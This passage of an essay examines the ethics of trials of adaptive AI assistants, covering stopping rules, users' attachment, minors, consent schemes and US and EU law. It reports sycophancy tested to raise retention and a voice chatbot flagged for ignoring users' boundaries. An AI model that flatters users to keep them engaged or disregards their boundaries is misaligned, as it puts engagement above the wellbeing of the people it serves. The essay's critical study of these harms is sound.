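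With repeated randomization, the uncertainty can end for one user while it continues for the group. Take the woman whose mood averaged one point lower in her weeks with adaptation, in a trial where the average effect across users was zero. Suppose the difference was already one point after four of her eight pairs of weeks. By the shrinkage formula, with true effects varying between users by half a point, the probability that adaptation lowers her mood is

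- 50% at the start,
- 79% after four pairs of weeks,
- 92% after eight.

The group result gives no reason to stop the experiment, but by the end nobody could honestly tell the user that the two conditions were equally good for her.

The protocol should therefore set a stopping threshold for each user as well as for the group. If the probability of harm to a user reached 90%, say, she would stay with the non-adapting version, and the analysis would keep her data up to that point. Stopping at a bad moment tends to inflate the estimate of harm, but that is less serious than returning her to a condition that probably makes her feel worse.

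Some users have a clear preference from the beginning. Meyer and colleagues mention the trial that compared removing the whole breast with removing only the tumour. Even if experts were uncertain, a woman could reasonably prefer one operation's side effects. Likewise, a user who hates being remembered has a good reason to refuse randomization, however uncertain researchers are about memory in general.

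### Taking a companion away

The right to leave a trial at any time gives users little protection if leaving is painful. A user who quits may lose an assistant that knows her history and that she considers a friend. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The rise in sadness during the last week of the trial by Kirk and colleagues may have been a milder form of the same reaction.

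An N-of-1 trial can cause such a loss repeatedly. In a trial of eight pairs of weeks, with memory on for one week of each pair and off for the other in random order, the assistant would lose its memory of the user about six times on average, four times within pairs and 1.75 times between them. Switching between the current profile and a frozen copy would be kinder than removing memory altogether.

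When the study ends, participants should be able to keep or export their profile, unless it has harmed them, and researchers should not withdraw the assistant abruptly. The consent form also needs to warn participants that they may become attached to the assistant, because someone who has never used one like it may not foresee this. For those who do become attached, researchers should plan a gradual ending and a conversation with a person.

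### Minors and people in crisis

Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, although they cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions. Excluding teenagers protects them from the trial's risks, but not from the risks of the companions they already use. Faden and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where researchers have so often avoided studying pregnant women that doctors lack evidence on how to treat chronic illnesses during pregnancy.

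It would be reasonable to test a new form of adaptation in adults first. Trials with teenagers could then begin with changes meant to protect them, such as storing fewer emotional disclosures. Both the parent and the teenager should agree to the trial. But a teenager may tell an assistant things she hides from her parents, so their permission shouldn't give them access to her conversations. The researchers also need to verify that the permission came from a parent, since someone else could tick a consent box.

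People in a psychotic or suicidal crisis may be unable to weigh the risks of a study, and consent they gave when well doesn't automatically cover the crisis. The safety rules described earlier already remove them from randomization. Researchers could also borrow from advance directives, in which patients say beforehand how they want doctors to treat them. At enrolment, each participant would state whom the team may contact in a crisis and whether their data may stay in the study.

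### Experiments that optimize engagement

In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former US consumer protection officials list questions for AI companies. Among other things, they ask whether a company has run A/B tests comparing sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour to measure growth, retention or conversion to paid accounts. They also ask whether longer memory increases subscriptions and whether it makes harmful replies more likely.

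The argument that companies owe it to users to experiment only weakly supports a test that measures nothing but engagement. Such a test exposes users to a risk so that the company can learn something useful to itself. The result can even make things worse, because a company that learns that flattery keeps people subscribed has a new reason to flatter them. An experiment may record engagement, but it should also measure harm, and the company should commit in advance not to release a harmful version, however popular it is.

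### Three ways to ask for consent

A company that wants to experiment continually could ask for consent in three ways:

| | Opt-in panel | Standing consent with reminders | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| How users take part | They volunteer for a study they have read about | They agree once to a described class of small experiments | They are included unless they refuse |
| Main weakness | Volunteers may be unusual | People forget what they agreed to | Many never see the notice |
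| Suitable for | Memory, tone, anything that could affect mental health | Layout, length, timing of reminders | Staged release of a change already judged safe for everyone |

Large companies could probably find enough volunteers. If one in a thousand of a company's 100 million users joined a panel, it would have 100,000 members. With half of them in each condition, researchers could distinguish a 1.2% rate of some bad event from a 1.0% rate, since the difference would be 0.2 ± 0.13 percentage points.

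Volunteers may be less vulnerable than other users, though. Suppose adaptation harms 3% of lonely users and 0.5% of everyone else. If 20% of all users are lonely but only 5% of the volunteers are, the harm rate would be about 0.6% in the volunteer panel but 1% among all users. Researchers can correct for this if they measure loneliness and know how common it is among all users, but traits they haven't measured could still bias the estimate.

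A panel is too small to detect the rarest harms, such as a psychotic episode in one user per 100,000. Only a staged release to millions could detect these. An opt-out seems defensible for such a release because the company already intends to give everyone the feature, so randomization affects only who gets it first. The company should still announce the staged release and offer the opt-out inside the assistant rather than deep in a policy document.

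When advance notice would spoil a study, researchers sometimes explain it to participants afterwards, which is called *debriefing*. This suits a brief and harmless test, but it works poorly after six months, when the user may already have acted on what the assistant told her. Asking for consent beforehand won't satisfy everybody either. Vogt and colleagues report that in separate work, many people objected to experiments even when the description said that participants would give consent.

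### How two month-long trials protected participants

Kirk and colleagues obtained approval from the UK AI Security Institute and an ethics committee at Oxford, and informed consent from every participant. Participants could press a "Report Harm" button in any conversation to end the session and alert the researchers. They also received educational material every week. When the trial ended, the researchers explained its purpose and gave everyone resources on relationships with AI. Some 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the trial.

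People pressed the button only because of technical problems. This suggests that the conversations caused little acute distress, but users wouldn't press a button to report a harm they don't notice, or even enjoy, such as growing dependence. The researchers' weekly questions about attachment were better suited to detecting such harms. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks. Although they could miss one session a week, a bonus gives someone who feels worse a reason to stay. Paying for the time already spent would avoid this.

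An ethics board also approved the trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues. Four of its eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which gave the team access to the product but makes independent oversight more important. In an exploratory analysis, an automated classifier flagged 14.2% of the emotionally engaging voice's messages as ignoring users' boundaries, compared with 3.2% for text. Some of this may come from the voice interrupting people. If researchers ran such a classifier every day, they could correct this kind of fault during the trial.

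Fang and colleagues also found that people who had used companion chatbots before, or who saw the chatbot as a friend, tended to end up more dependent. These associations may not be causal, but they could help researchers decide whom to contact more often.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Common Rule, the main set of federal regulations on research with people, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company that pays for its own experiments usually doesn't have to follow it. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a company can argue that an A/B test doesn't count as research because it serves only to improve its own product. Some states go further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to all research on people there, whoever funds it.

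Working with a university doesn't necessarily mean that users are asked for consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* tested vaccination adverts on Meta's platforms. The University of Texas at Austin approved the study without informed consent because the researchers saw only aggregate statistics. Restricting what researchers see is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it doesn't change what the platform does to its users.

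Where the Common Rule applies, researchers must explain a study's purpose, duration and foreseeable risks, and participants can leave without penalty. An ethics board can waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights and welfare. A trial of an assistant's memory would seldom qualify for a waiver, because a large company can find volunteers. For children, the rule generally requires a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement.

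Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act regulates tests of certain high-risk AI systems under real-world conditions before they go on the market. The provider must submit a plan to the national authority, and the plan normally counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. The provider must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, report serious incidents, and make sure that the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded.

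Article 61 requires informed consent before the test begins. The provider must explain the test's aims, its duration, any inconvenience, and the right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. It must also give each participant a copy of the consent record. Participants who withdraw can demand the deletion of their personal data.

These rules would suit a trial of an adapting assistant, but they don't cover most such trials. The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, not general conversation, though it could include an assistant that infers emotions from a user's voice. The articles also don't apply to A/B tests of a product already on the market. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone planning a trial needs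 to check which dates are in force.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. Its rules on consent and ethics review then apply to clinical studies even if they receive no federal money. Since January 2024, ethics boards have been able to waive consent in some minimal-risk studies under these rules too.

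For AI devices that change after approval, the FDA accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. According to FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the plan should state whether updates happen automatically and whether they differ between sites or patients. An algorithm that chooses among four types of reminder could fit such a plan, but an assistant that can learn almost any style from the replies one patient approves of would be much harder to describe in advance.

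When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorized any such device. A company needs the FDA's authorization to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but a general assistant that people use every night to talk about their depression can escape review if its maker doesn't present it as a treatment.
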